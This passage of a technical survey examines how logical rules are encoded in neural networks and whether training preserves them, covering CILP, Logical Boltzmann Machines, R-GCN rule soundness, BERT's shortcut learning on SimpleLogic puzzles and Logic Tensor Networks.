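### Satisfiability and entailment

Tran and colleagues also tested LBMs on random satisfiability problems. Gibbs sampling solved problems with fewer than 40 variables but often got stuck in local minima on larger ones. Gradient descent on the free energy had trouble beyond 20 variables. Two general-purpose random optimisers, dual annealing and differential evolution, solved problems with up to 100 variables according to the 2025 chapter, and about 200 according to the 2023 paper. Both publications acknowledge that symbolic solvers are far better.

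In a related test, the goal was to satisfy as many of 1,260 clauses as possible within 300 seconds. Over six problems, LBM satisfied 1,078 clauses on average and the symbolic solver Loandra 1,089. An approximate answer like this may be good enough for optimisation, but not for proving entailment.

To check whether a knowledge base entails a sentence, one can search for a logical model of the knowledge base in which the sentence is false. Finding one refutes the entailment, but a failed search proves it only if the search was exhaustive. If Gibbs sampling does not lower the free energy in 1,000 steps, Tran and colleagues conclude that the formula is "likely unsatisfiable". An inference engine that used this rule could report entailments that do not hold, so it would be unsound in the logician's sense even with a correct energy function.

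### Learning with encoded rules

Tran and d'Avila Garcez then compared LBM with ALEPH, which learns symbolic rules; CILP++, an extension of CILP for relational data; and an ordinary RBM without encoded knowledge. The tasks, covering seven datasets, were to predict which molecules cause mutations, classify chess endgames, identify relationships in a university department, and predict four properties of Alzheimer's drugs. The LBM had 50 hidden units in addition to those built from the rules, and the ordinary RBM had 100 in total. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the two Boltzmann machines.

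| Dataset | ALEPH | CILP++ | RBM | LBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 80.85 | 91.70 | 95.55 ± 1.36 | 96.28 ± 1.21 |
| Chess endgame | 99.60 | 98.42 | 99.70 ± 0.11 | 99.80 ± 0.09 |
| University | 84.91 | 70.01 | 89.14 ± 0.46 | 89.43 ± 0.42 |
| Alzheimer's: amine | 78.71 | 78.99 | 79.13 ± 1.14 | 78.25 ± 1.07 |
| Alzheimer's: acetyl | 69.46 | 65.47 | 62.93 ± 0.31 | 66.82 ± 0.28 |
| Alzheimer's: memory | 68.57 | 60.44 | 68.54 ± 0.97 | 71.84 ± 0.88 |
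| Alzheimer's: toxic | 80.50 | 81.73 | 82.71 ± 1.18 | 84.95 ± 1.04 |

LBM has the highest accuracy on five of the seven datasets. The comparison with the ordinary RBM is the most informative, because the figures for ALEPH and CILP++ come from an earlier paper. Encoded knowledge clearly helped by 2 to 4 points on the acetyl, memory and toxic datasets. On the other four, the confidence intervals overlap.

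The equivalence theorem may not apply to these networks. Tran and d'Avila Garcez write that they created one hidden unit per clause, whereas the theorem requires one per conjunct. If a clause is a whole rule, such as "y if $x_1$ and not $x_2$", its single unit can represent only the case in which $x_1$ and y are true and $x_2$ is false. This is enough to predict y, because the rule's other conjuncts do not contain y and so favour neither of its values. But the network then assigns a higher energy to assignments in which the rule's condition fails, although these also satisfy the rule.

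The comparison with an ordinary RBM does not test whether soundness makes a difference, because that RBM has no rules. Tran and d'Avila Garcez came closer in another experiment, which placed an LBM on top of image-recognition networks that had to identify objects and decide whether one was part of another. They compared it with several systems, including Deep Logic Networks, an earlier method for encoding rules in RBMs that, as they point out, has no soundness result. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LBM scored 0.828 for object types and 0.645 for parts, while Deep Logic Networks scored 0.791 and 0.605. However, the two systems differ in much more than whether they have a soundness proof, and the scores do not show whether either system reached its right answers for the right reasons.

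In the seven-dataset comparison, training could also change every weight, including those built from the rules. The margins in an LBM are small. With ε = 0.5, the hidden unit for "A and C" has two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5. If training raises the weight from A above 1.5, A alone gives the unit a positive input, and the network starts to favour states in which A is true and C is false.

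## Whether encoded rules survive training

Training can change the weights of a CILP network, like those of a Logical Boltzmann Machine, but the soundness proof covers only the weights the designers chose. Backpropagation adjusts the weights only to reduce the error on the training examples, which has no term for the rules.

### How a rule loses a condition

CILP's example program contains the rule "A if B, C and not D". The hidden neuron for this rule has weights of 7 from B and C, a weight of −7 from D and a threshold of 11.2. Suppose training lowers the weight from C and changes nothing else.

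| Weight from C | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7 | The soundness proof applies. |
| 6.97 | The proof no longer applies, because the neuron misses the cut-off of 0.6 for the least favourable inputs. |
| 3 | The network still agrees with the program on every input that consists of 1s and −1s. |
| 1.9 | If B is true and C, D, E and F are false, A comes out true, with a value of 0.65. |

Reducing the weight by less than half a per cent is enough to make the proof inapplicable, but the network still follows the rule until the weight has shrunk by more than half. At a weight of 1.9, the network in effect encodes "A if B and not D" instead.

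When a training example labels A true while B is true and C and D are false, backpropagation raises A's output by lowering the weight from C, strengthening the weights from B and D, and lowering the threshold. Examples in which A is false because C is false raise the weight from C instead. Without such examples in the data, training can remove the rule's requirement that C be true.

Training can also override a rule without changing its weights. Suppose a spare hidden neuron learns to switch on whenever B and C are true and D is false. A weight of −8 from this neuron to A is enough to turn A off, unless the other rule for A fires too. The original rule's hidden neuron still works as designed, so inspecting it would not reveal the change.

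d'Avila Garcez and Odense, who concede that nothing guarantees the survival of encoded rules, write that one would hope for training to preserve knowledge that is relevant and useful to the data. The hope is reasonable where the training examples exercise a rule, because breaking the rule then increases the error. It has little basis where they do not.

### Rules that ought to change

Engineers often train a network to correct its rules, so losing a rule in training is not always damage. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, call their splice-junction rules "roughly-correct" and rely on training to adjust them. d'Avila Garcez and Odense likewise expect prior knowledge to be partial and to need frequent revision. The promoter rules are an extreme case, because a network that preserved them perfectly would reject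 every promoter and be only 50% accurate.

However, backpropagation corrects a bad rule and drops a necessary condition by the same means. In the hospital example, the outbreak data would weaken the requirement for a positive laboratory test just as they would weaken a requirement the experts had got wrong. Accuracy on outbreak patients would improve in both cases, so someone has to compare the trained network's rules with the original ones and decide which are right.

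### What CILP's experiments measured

The lecture slides *Neural-Symbolic Integration Strategies* report the CILP system's test accuracy on the two DNA tasks that Towell and Shavlik used for KBANN.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules without training | 50% | 61% |
| CILP after training | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Best system that learned from examples alone | 94.3% | 93.5% |

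CILP's promoter score amounts to three errors in 106 sequences, so the trained networks recognised at least 50 promoters that the rules reject. On splice junctions, the networks' outputs must have differed from those of the rules on about a third of the examples. Training had therefore changed what the networks computed, as intended. The slides give test accuracy, training speed and performance with few examples, but not how much of the original program remained.

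The slides also list CILP's "provably sound translation algorithm" among the sources of its strength. Since KBANN's translation can contradict its rules, comparing the two systems nearly tests the claim about unsound encodings, but the evidence is thin. Vidal's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* reports four errors for KBANN on the promoter task and eight for ordinary backpropagation, which would put CILP ahead of KBANN by a single sequence. On splice junctions, the slides report 90.2% for KBANN, 4.6 points below CILP, but the two systems also differ in their layers and activation functions. The slides' summary describes CILP's test performance as "comparable" with both KBANN and backpropagation.

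d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva (1997), in *Applying the connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system to power system diagnosis*, report good preliminary results on a third task, which was to diagnose faults in a simplified power plant. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues add that one can extract a revised logic program from the trained network. An engineer could then compare this program with the original.

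One experiment on the CILP slides is small enough to check by hand. It starts from three rules about a suspect: guilty if there are fingerprints, not guilty if there is an alibi, and guilty if an informer says so. The training examples teach the network that fingerprints outweigh an alibi and that an alibi outweighs an informer. Write $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the hidden neurons of the three rules, each with the value 1 or −1. With the weights and thresholds after training, the totals at the two output neurons are:

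$$\text{guilty: } 3.97r_1 - 1.93r_2 + 1.94r_3 + 1.93$$
$$\text{not guilty: } -1.93r_1 + 1.94r_2 - 1.93$$

| Evidence | Total at "guilty" | Total at "not guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, with or without the rest | at least 2.03 | at most −1.92 |
| Alibi but no fingerprints | at most −2.03 | 1.94 |
| Informer only | 1.83 | −1.94 |
| None | −2.05 | −1.94 |

All eight combinations of evidence give the intended verdict. If the hidden neurons still follow their rules, the network has kept all three and learned their order of priority. This is an easy case because the examples on the slides cover six of the eight combinations, whereas real tasks have far more combinations than examples.

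### Reading the rules back out

Checking a larger network requires *rule extraction*, a method of turning trained weights back into rules. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes such a method for networks built from rules. The method assumes that each neuron still stands for the same atom after training and that its value stays close to 0 or 1. The paper reports that trained networks support both assumptions. This is evidence that neurons keep their roles, but the conditions that activate them can still change. For example, a neuron can still represent "infected" after the network has stopped requiring a laboratory test.

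d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, prove that their extraction method is sound. An extracted rule is sound for a network if the network reaches the rule's conclusion on every input that satisfies the rule's conditions. Here the network is the standard, whereas for an encoding the standard is the program. If a network diagnoses infections without a test, a sound extraction method returns a rule that does not mention the test.

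Trying every input quickly becomes impossible, because n true-or-false inputs have $2^n$ combinations. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues reduce the work by ordering the input vectors. Take the network whose weight from C has fallen to 1.9, and keep E and F false. Each of the conditions "B", "C" and "not D" can only help to switch A on. So if A is on for one input, it is also on for every input that satisfies the same conditions and more. An engineer can start from the top:

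- With all three conditions satisfied, A is on.
- With only B and C satisfied, A is off, so it is also off with B alone, with C alone and with no condition satisfied.
- With only C and "not D" satisfied, A is off, so it is also off with "not D" alone.
- With only B and "not D" satisfied, A is on.

Four queries are enough to determine the output for all eight inputs. The smallest set of conditions that turns A on gives the rule "A if B and not D". This rule lacks C, which appears in the original rule.

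D'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete for networks they call *regular*. For other networks, they extract rules from each regular subnetwork and combine these rules in a way that preserves soundness but not completeness. A rule missing from the extracted set may therefore still hold in the network.

The ordering saves many queries, but the resulting set of rules can still be enormous. If an atom is true whenever at least 10 of 20 inputs are on, each of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 inputs gives a separate rule. Pruning and simplification rules help, but they cannot make every network's behaviour short to describe.

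In their experiments, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues extracted rules with very high fidelity to the network. Fidelity measures the quality of the extraction, so it could be just as high for a network that had lost every rule its designers encoded.

### Near-perfect accuracy without a sound rule

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, applied the same notion of a sound rule to a popular kind of neural network. In most of their experiments, they generated facts for the training data from known rules, then checked whether the trained network followed those rules. Because they did not encode any rules in the weights, the study tests whether training produces sound rules, not whether it preserves encoded ones.

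The networks complete *knowledge graphs*, which store facts such as "Oslo is the capital of Norway" as labelled links between entities. In a relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), each entity has a list of numbers called *channels*. Each layer updates an entity's channels by adding up its neighbours' values, weighted by the type of link. Each output channel corresponds to one predicate, and the network predicts a fact if the channel's value reaches a threshold.

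Let $T_r(D)$ be the facts that a rule r derives from a dataset D, and $T_N(D)$ the facts that the network N predicts from it. The rule is sound for the network if

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_N(D) \quad\text{for every dataset } D.$$

Morris and colleagues consider rules without negation. Such rules are *monotonic*, meaning that adding facts never removes a conclusion. In a network with negative weights, adding facts can remove one. Suppose the facts that satisfy a rule's conditions contribute 3 to an output channel, the threshold is 0.5, and each additional neighbour of a certain kind contributes −0.01. With 251 such neighbours, the total falls to 0.49, and the network no longer predicts the conclusion although the rule's conditions still hold.

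The theorem generalises this example. Morris and colleagues call an output channel *unbounded* if some chain of links can carry to it a negative contribution that grows with the number of entities at the far end. They prove that no rule whose conclusion belongs to an unbounded channel is sound. For any such rule, they start from a dataset that satisfies its conditions and add entities until the channel falls below the threshold. The proof assumes that all layers before the last use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative totals with 0.

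In every R-GCN trained in the standard way, all output channels were unbounded, so no rule was sound. A variant, MGCN, was trained with all negative weights set to zero after each training step. The table compares the two on datasets extended with known rules. WN and FB are the two original collections of facts.

| Rules used to generate facts | R-GCN accuracy | MGCN accuracy | Negation-free rules that are sound for MGCN |
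|---|---|---|---|
| WN, hierarchy, many examples | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| WN, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| FB, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| WN, hierarchy, with and without negation | 89.0% | 66.87% | 52% |

A hierarchy rule has the form "if x stands in relation R to y, then x stands in relation S to y", and a symmetry rule has the form "if x stands in relation R to y, then y stands in relation R to x". Although these rules are simple and the R-GCN reached 99.66% accuracy, it had no sound rules.

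If a network has no negative weights, adding facts never lowers a channel's value. To check a rule, it is therefore enough to give the network only the facts in the rule's conditions, in each possible arrangement. If the network predicts the conclusion every time, it will also do so for any dataset that contains those facts. The ordering of input vectors allows the same shortcut.

On data from negation-free rules, the restriction usually improved test accuracy and otherwise reduced it very little, although the R-GCN fitted the training data more closely. When some of the generating rules contained "not", accuracy fell by 22 points because MGCN cannot represent such rules. On another mixed dataset, it fell by 21 points, and only 59% of MGCN's positive predictions were correct. Morris and colleagues conclude that MGCN was learning the rules with the negation left out.

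They also tried a compromise that sets only the smallest weights to zero, until more than a chosen share of the output channels is monotonic. On the mixed hierarchy data, the mildest setting reduced accuracy from 89% to 79% and made none of the generating rules sound. When more than half of the channels had to be monotonic, accuracy was 70%, and 30% of the negation-free rules were sound.

The criterion is strict because it covers every possible dataset, including graphs with far more links than any in the training data. An R-GCN without a single sound rule may still follow a rule on every realistic graph. The result also depends on summing neighbours' values, and Morris and colleagues say it is unclear how to extract sound rules from networks that average them. Still, the result shows that a network can be almost perfectly accurate and have no sound rules. It also suggests that rules encoded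 in such a network would be fragile, because even if engineers started with sound rules, one small negative weight learned later could make a channel unbounded and so invalidate every rule for that predicate.

### Constraints that last through training

One way to protect a rule during training is to build it into the network's structure, so that it holds whatever the weights are. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call this a *hard encoding*. Their example is an output layer that always selects the single category with the highest score, which enforces the rule "exactly one category is true". But few rules about DNA or disease correspond to a standard type of layer.

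*Logical Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more general method, which restricts the weights throughout training. Each neuron represents an atom or a logical connective in a formula. In the simplest version, an "or" neuron with inputs $x_i$ between 0 and 1 computes

$$1-\beta+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. A value of at least α counts as true, and a value of at most 1 − α as false. The neuron remains an "or" as long as its weights $w_i$ and its bias β satisfy two constraints:

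$$1-\beta+\alpha w_i \ge \alpha \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad 1-\beta+(1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i \le 1-\alpha.$$

The first constraint ensures that one true input is enough to make the result true, even if all the others are 0. The second ensures that the result is false if every input is false. With two inputs, α = 0.9 and β = 1.2, each weight must be at least 1.22, and the two can total at most 3. Training can make one input more influential than the other, but it cannot reduce either weight to 0.

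For n inputs, weights can satisfy both constraints only if α is greater than n/(n + 1). This is CILP's condition on its cut-off, converted from the scale of −1 to 1. CILP's designers use such inequalities once, to choose the initial weights, whereas a Logical Neural Network has to satisfy them after every update. *Logical Neural Networks* points out that the neurons in the best-known earlier system for converting logical statements into networks do not necessarily keep behaving as logic gates.

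The constraints prevent any weight from reaching zero, so training cannot remove an unnecessary condition from a rule, a change that the overly strict promoter rules need. *Logical Neural Networks* offers two remedies. Slack variables allow violations of the constraints, but a neuron that uses them may stop acting as a gate. Specially shaped activation functions keep the correct behaviour for clearly true or false inputs without constraints, and let weights drop towards zero.

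A Logical Neural Network can also revise a rule without changing its connectives. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the truth of every formula, and its training objective penalises contradictions, where a formula's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. In an experiment with plausible but partly false rules about smoking, cancer and friendship among eight people, training relaxed the bounds on the conflicting rules until no contradiction remained. An engineer can read these bounds to see which rules the data have weakened, without extracting a program from the weights.

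## BERT on logic puzzles, where training missed a correct encoding

The relational networks that Morris and colleagues trained were almost perfectly accurate without following a single sound rule. Such a failure may occur because the architecture cannot represent the right solution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ruled this out for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by constructing weights with which it solves a class of logic puzzles exactly. But when they trained BERT on the same puzzles, it learned a different method.

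BERT is a *transformer*, a network that represents each word of a text by a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, *attention* updates each vector using information from the others, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately.

### SimpleLogic

A puzzle in SimpleLogic, as Zhang and colleagues call their collection, consists of facts, if-then rules without negation, and a query. The solver has to decide whether the query follows. The atoms are statements such as "Alice is tender", with adjectives from a list of 150 whose ordinary meaning plays no role. A puzzle has between 5 and 30 atoms and at most four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. The *depth* of a true query is the number of steps in its shallowest proof, and it ranges from 0 to 6. For a false query, it measures how far one has to search before every attempted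 proof fails. Van den Broeck (2023), one of the paper's authors, put the number of possible puzzles at about $10^{360}$ in his talk *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*

One example from the paper has 66 rules and three facts: Alice is shiny, tender and lonely. The query is whether she is dull. Forward chaining, the repeated application of $T_P$, finds the answer in three steps.

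| Step | New atoms | Rule that leads to the query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | shiny, tender, lonely | (facts) |
| 1 | tame, hypocritical, homely | tame if shiny |
| 2 | friendly, perfect, helpless, proud | friendly if tame |
| 3 | dull, quaint, mean, combative, elegant | dull if friendly |

### Weights that solve every puzzle

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, a BERT model with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic puzzle of depth n − 2 or less. The standard model has twelve layers, which is enough for depth 10. This network receives the rules as text and its weights encode the procedure for applying them, whereas the weights of a CILP network encode one particular program.

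The first layer converts the text into one vector per rule. Each vector has three segments for the rule's conditions and one for its head. Each segment holds a truth value and a *signature*, a list of numbers that identifies the atom. The dot product of a signature with itself is 1, and with any other signature it is less than 0.5. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, a dummy atom that is always true fills each unused segment. A fact P becomes "P if true". The query Q becomes "Q if Q" and is stored at the first position of the text.

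Each later layer applies all the rules once, in two stages:

1. For each condition, attention searches for rules whose head has the same signature, giving preference to heads that are already true, and copies the truth value it finds. The result lies between 0.8 and 1 if some rule or fact has established the atom, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise.
2. The feed-forward network adds the three results to get a sum s and sets the truth value of the head to
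$$10\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2.4)].$$

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives exactly 1. If any fails, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the formula gives exactly 0. So near misses cannot add up as they do in KBANN, and each layer removes small errors. The last layer brings the query's truth value to the first position, where BERT gives its answer.

If no rule concludes an atom, attention could copy the truth value of a different atom, because it always takes a value from somewhere. The construction prevents this by adding the rule "P if false" for every atom P in the text.

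Zhang and colleagues programmed these weights into the standard BERT architecture. The resulting network solved all the puzzles up to depth 10.

### What training found instead

To train BERT, they needed a way to generate puzzles. Choosing uniformly from all possible puzzles would not work, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 atoms and 120 rules. They therefore used two other methods:

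- *Rule-priority* sampling (RP) picks the numbers of atoms, facts and rules at random, fills in random facts, rules and a query, and then computes the answer.
- *Label-priority* sampling (LP) first decides at random which atoms are true, and then adds facts and rules that agree with this choice.

Both methods can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, though with different probabilities. Each dataset contained 560,000 puzzles, 80,000 for each depth. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

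| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

BERT did well only on puzzles sampled like its training data, whereas a network that applied the rules would do well however the puzzles were sampled. Training on both kinds did not solve the problem, because accuracy collapsed again on LP*, a slight variation of LP in which atoms tend to have more alternative proofs. The version published a year later, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023), reports similar behaviour in T5, another transformer.

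### Counting rules instead of applying them

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to *statistical features*, properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer without determining it. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule cannot invalidate a proof, so the query is more likely to follow in puzzles with more rules.

A tiny version of the task shows how strong this effect can be. It has three atoms, A, B and Q, with A as the only fact and Q as the query. There are six possible rules with one condition, such as "Q if A" and "B if Q". The query follows if the puzzle contains "Q if A", or both "B if A" and "Q if B".

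| Number of rules | Possible rule sets | Sets from which Q follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If every number of rules is equally common, a program that answers "true" whenever there are at least three rules is right 85% of the time without reading any of the rules.

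One can try to remove the correlation by balancing the answers. For puzzles with two rules, this means deciding by coin toss whether Q should follow, then picking at random a rule set that gives that answer. Counting rules then no longer helps predict the answer to these puzzles, but another feature does. At least one rule has Q as its head in every set from which Q follows, but in only three of the nine sets from which it does not. Answering "true" whenever some rule has Q as its head is therefore right 83% of the time, even though it ignores whether the rule's condition holds. Puzzles with five or six rules cannot be balanced because Q always follows.

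This second feature may also explain why changing the sampling method hurts performance so much. LP divides the atoms into layers and gives every atom above the lowest layer at least one rule that concludes it, whether the atom is true or false. A network that had learned to check for such a rule would often give wrong answers on LP examples.

In the RP dataset, the query follows in about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. To test whether BERT used this pattern, Zhang and colleagues created a balanced version of RP in which the number of rules no longer predicts the answer in puzzles with up to 80 rules. At depth 6, BERT trained on the original RP data scored 95.5% on ordinary RP puzzles and 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. The balanced puzzles might instead be harder, since balancing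 removes many true queries from puzzles with a lot of rules, but BERT trained on balanced data dropped only from 97.0% to 94.4%, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. Balanced training also raised accuracy on LP puzzles of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, still far below what a correct procedure would achieve.

Removing more features quickly requires generating an impractical number of puzzles. If a share p of a group of puzzles is true, balancing the group means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. This leaves a share of 2(1 − p), so the number of puzzles generated must be at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times the number kept. Zhang and colleagues calculated this for a combination of three features, including the average number of atoms per rule.

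| Puzzles with | Share of true queries | Puzzles needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| and 2.65 to 2.75 atoms per rule | 97.5% | 20 |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Even when balancing only the number of rules, they stopped at 80 rules, because going up to 110 would have required over a hundred times as many puzzles. They also argue that many features are too complex for anyone to identify, let alone remove.

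Their study shows that an architecture can represent a provably correct solution while training settles on correlations that are almost as accurate on the training distribution. It also shows that a network can be right for the wrong reason even when nobody has encoded any knowledge in it. But the experiments always started BERT from its usual weights, not the constructed ones, so they do not show whether starting with a correct encoding would have helped.

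### Starting from correct weights

Training could make the constructed weights worse, even though they already answer every training puzzle correctly. Training often penalises large weights, and the construction needs some. It multiplies the match scores by a constant of more than 690 to make attention concentrate on the best match. A penalty could shrink this constant until attention mixed up different atoms.

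Since 2022, researchers have had tools that generate correct weights automatically. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into transformer weights, mainly so that researchers can test interpretability methods on networks they fully understand. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) uses another compiler, PARAT, to build a transformer that solves propositional satisfiability problems. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) developed *ALTA*, a programming language and compiler that also supports loops. It translates part of each program into if-then rules and, like CILP, gives each rule a hidden neuron.

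Shaw and colleagues prove that slightly changing any single compiled weight makes the training objective worse if the rules are *minimal* for the training set, meaning that removing any rule, or any condition of a rule, would change an output on the training data. If the rules are not minimal, this guarantee fails, and a penalty on large weights favours dropping any condition that no training example tests, as could happen to C in CILP's example rule. The theorem assumes that training supervises every intermediate step of the program, which constrains the weights more than supervising only the final answers.

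Shaw and colleagues' experiments on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, show the same pattern as the BERT experiments. One compiled program moves through the string, flips a bit at each 1, and is correct for any length if the network has enough layers. Transformers trained on strings of up to 20 digits instead behaved like a program that counts the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd. They handled some longer strings but failed when a string had more 1s than any in the training data. In the experiments with supervised intermediate steps, Shaw and colleagues compiled some of the weights and trained the rest, so they did not test how further training affects a complete, correct encoding.

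Two other studies did continue training from compiled weights. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) trained Tracr models further on data with a spurious correlation. The models learned what the paper calls a "wrapper", which the experiments traced to a few weights. Pruning these weights improved performance again, so at least part of the original computation had survived. The wrapper resembles the spare neuron that overrides a CILP rule without altering it.

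Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, compiled graph algorithms such as breadth-first search into graph neural networks. They expected the compiled solutions to be unstable, because compiled weights are mostly zero and look quite different from learned ones. When they trained the networks further, the weights drifted away from the correct solution or not depending on the random order of the training data. They write that Zhang and colleagues had already seen such drift with a compiled logic algorithm, but Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper reports no such experiment.

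Both results suggest that starting training with a correct encoding offers limited protection against errors. Neither shows whether BERT would rely less on counting rules if its training began with the constructed weights.

### Current models on similar puzzles

BERT is small and old by today's standards, and the best models of 2025 did far better on puzzles of this type. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) generated new SimpleLogic puzzles with depths of up to 11. In a second test set, they replaced the adjectives with random character strings. They tested large models without training them on the task, and fine-tuned smaller ones on 40,000 puzzles that used adjectives and had depths of up to 7.

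| Model | Accuracy with adjectives | Accuracy with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |
| BART-base, fine-tuned | 74% | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 73% | 53% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 71% | 61% |

Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy dropped by 28 points when the atoms became meaningless, although the logic stayed the same. Formatting may explain some of this drop, since Roy and colleagues recorded a 0 whenever a model repeatedly failed to return a usable answer. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the shallowest puzzles to about 50% on the deepest.

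GPT-5's perfect score qualifies a remark Van den Broeck made in 2023. Asked whether bigger transformers would solve the problem, he answered, "No, already 99% accurate". He presumably meant that a model with so few errors on its training distribution has little left to learn from it, whatever its size. This may still hold for models trained only on such puzzles, but GPT-5 learned from far more varied data. It also works through intermediate steps before it answers, so, unlike in BERT, the number of layers does not limit the number of reasoning steps. Roy and colleagues suspect that this and the model's size explain the result. But by their rough estimate, GPT-5 needed 90 hours for a test set that BART-base finished in six minutes.

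Each test set has 3,600 puzzles, so a perfect score makes an error rate above 0.1% on such puzzles unlikely. It does not prove that GPT-5 applies the rules correctly to every puzzle, and Roy and colleagues did not repeat the switch between RP and LP that revealed BERT's failure.

*A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) tested language models on another logical task, judging syllogisms by the standards of modern logic. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length were more consistent, but prompting a model to think step by step helped little. Some errors persisted in all settings, such as those on syllogisms about things that do not exist, and results differed between languages.

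Changing the architecture can also help. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) trained networks to find truth assignments that satisfy a formula. Building the formula's structure into the network improved how well negation generalised in two of three cases. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) uses a transformer designed so that renaming the atoms makes no difference. It clearly outperformed all the models it was compared with on propositional formulas more complex than those in its training data. The design guarantees only this one property of correct reasoning and leaves the rest to training, so the network could still learn to base its answers on the number of rules.

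## Fuzzy logic in the loss function

BERT's training objective rewarded correct answers but had no term for the rules that produced them. A soft encoding adds such a term. Most soft encodings of first-order rules use *fuzzy logic*, in which truth ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A degree of truth can change smoothly with a network's weights, so gradient descent can increase it. However, fuzzy connectives agree with classical logic only when truth values are 0 or 1, and the values during training are mostly in between.

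### Logic Tensor Networks

Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced the best-known system of this kind in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016). Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues give the full formalism in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020). A Logic Tensor Network (LTN) represents each object as numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Each predicate is a neural network that takes one or more objects and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1.

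Arithmetic then replaces the connectives. "Not A" is 1 − a. In the product version, "A and B" is ab, "A or B" is a + b − ab, and "if A then C", read as "not A or C", is 1 − a + ac. "For all" combines the truth values $u_1, \dots, u_n$ that a rule has for the individual objects:

$$1-\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-u_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The larger p is, the more the worst cases count. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), for example, still uses this formula and applies LTNs to cases such as loan applications.

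Take the rule "all ravens are black" and three images:

| Image | Raven | Black | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.93 |

With p = 2, the rule as a whole scores 0.70. Training changes the weights of the two predicate networks to raise this score and the scores of any other rules. Labelled examples can be added as further sentences, such as "image 1 shows a raven". *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* calls this a continuous form of abduction, because the rules stay fixed while training looks for facts that would make them true.

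### One interpretation per network

d'Avila Garcez and Odense classify such systems as distributed-atoms encodings with intersection as the aggregation function, like the network that compares two handwritten digits. The result is again a single interpretation, but a fuzzy one. The network is a neural model of its rules if that interpretation gives each rule the required degree of truth. If the requirement is 1 and the raven rule is the worst satisfied, the network's fidelity is 0.70 on one common measure.

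Even a perfectly trained LTN is usually only a neural model, because a single interpretation assigns a truth value to every atom, including those whose truth the rules don't determine. If the knowledge base is "A or B" and both atoms start at 0.5, the gradient raises both equally until they reach 1. A and B are then each true in the LTN, as they are in the network whose only stable state is (1, 1).

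Badreddine and colleagues address this with *refutation*, a search for an interpretation that satisfies the knowledge base but not the queried sentence. Here the search can find A = 0 and B = 1, so A does not follow. In one of their examples, refutation captures logical consequence better than querying a trained network. As with Logical Boltzmann Machines, failing to find a counterexample proves entailment only if the search was exhaustive.

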